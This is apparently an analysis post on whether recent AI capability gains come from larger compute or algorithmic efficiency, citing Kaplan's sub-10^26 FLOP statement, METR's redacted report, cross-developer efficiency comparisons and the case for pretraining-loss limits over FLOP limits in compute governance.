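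Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered an unusually large increase in compute as one possible explanation. Anthropic's Mythos model costs about five times as much to use as its predecessors, which suggests it is about five times as large. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with Mythos followed by a 1.63-fold faster trend fits the data well, though dprkay had to guess which of the unnamed models in the graph belonged to the Mythos family. Compute could explain much of the jump, but a single larger model would not make later models improve faster.

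Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted the most relevant parts of METR's report, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish said revealing what drives the acceleration would expose commercial secrets and help others speed up.

In a statement published on 4 December, Kaplan wrote that some Claude models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train. He also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of the models' training compute have typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the 10^26 FLOP limit includes reinforcement learning.

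The strongest public evidence for large efficiency gains without much larger runs is a Claude model that outperformed all earlier models and took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train. Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs by Epoch AI's estimate, so the Claude model was more than five times as efficient, measured by capabilities. Because the models come from different companies, part of the difference may reflect inefficient training at xAI rather than progress over time. Distillation from larger Claude models could also have helped.

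Other developers seem to have made smaller gains in pretraining. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* puts the gain over Kimi K2 at 2.5-fold for Kimi K3 and 3.3-fold for Meta's Muse Spark. Magic has a commercial interest in these comparisons because it sells its own models on their efficiency.

The disclosure affects agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. Plan A, one such proposal, would let researchers publish their algorithms on the assumption that every cluster able to exploit them is monitored. backslashN worries that training runs below 10^26 FLOPs may already be powerful enough to undermine this. Vladimir Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. Kaplan's statement covers most models, so Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest, may have taken more. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOPs and that newer methods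 cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3, so a model of the same quality would take 10^26.

Both companies are discussing limits on pretraining loss as an alternative to limits on FLOPs. A threefold efficiency gain lets a developer reach the same loss with a third of the FLOPs, so a limit on loss would not need constant revision as methods improve. It would apply equally to a developer who trained a better model by using more compute. But it would not measure progress in reinforcement learning, and companies would need comparable measurements of loss. Microsoft has shown that such measurements are possible by testing its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's text with the same tokenizer. MAI-2's loss was 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

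### The missing compute figures

OpenAI published losses without the FLOPs behind them, and Anthropic gave an upper limit on FLOPs for most of its recent models without a figure for any single one. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's FLOPs are 8-bit or 16-bit operations, which changes the chip time they represent by a factor of about two. A fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.80 could have come from much more compute, better methods, or both.

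To narrow this down, the companies would have to publish each model's loss and training compute, along with the scaling curve of at least one older method. Others could then calculate how much of the improvement the older method would have achieved with the larger budget. The companies probably have such curves already, because developers use them to plan their runs.

Even these figures would not show whether the older method could have used the larger budget in practice. OpenAI's failed attempts to scale up pretraining between 2024 and 2026 would be especially informative. If the runs became unstable or the chips could not work together efficiently, the later success was partly a gain in usable compute. If the runs finished normally but produced disappointing models, the cause was more likely a lack of good data or diminishing returns from the method. OpenAI has not said which of these happened.

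Total compute is also unknown, because neither company has published how much it used for experiments. Anthropic's individual runs may have been small, but Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If the efficiency gains took enormous numbers of experiments to find, they would be evidence that progress can continue if each run is capped, but not that it would continue if the total number of chips stopped growing.
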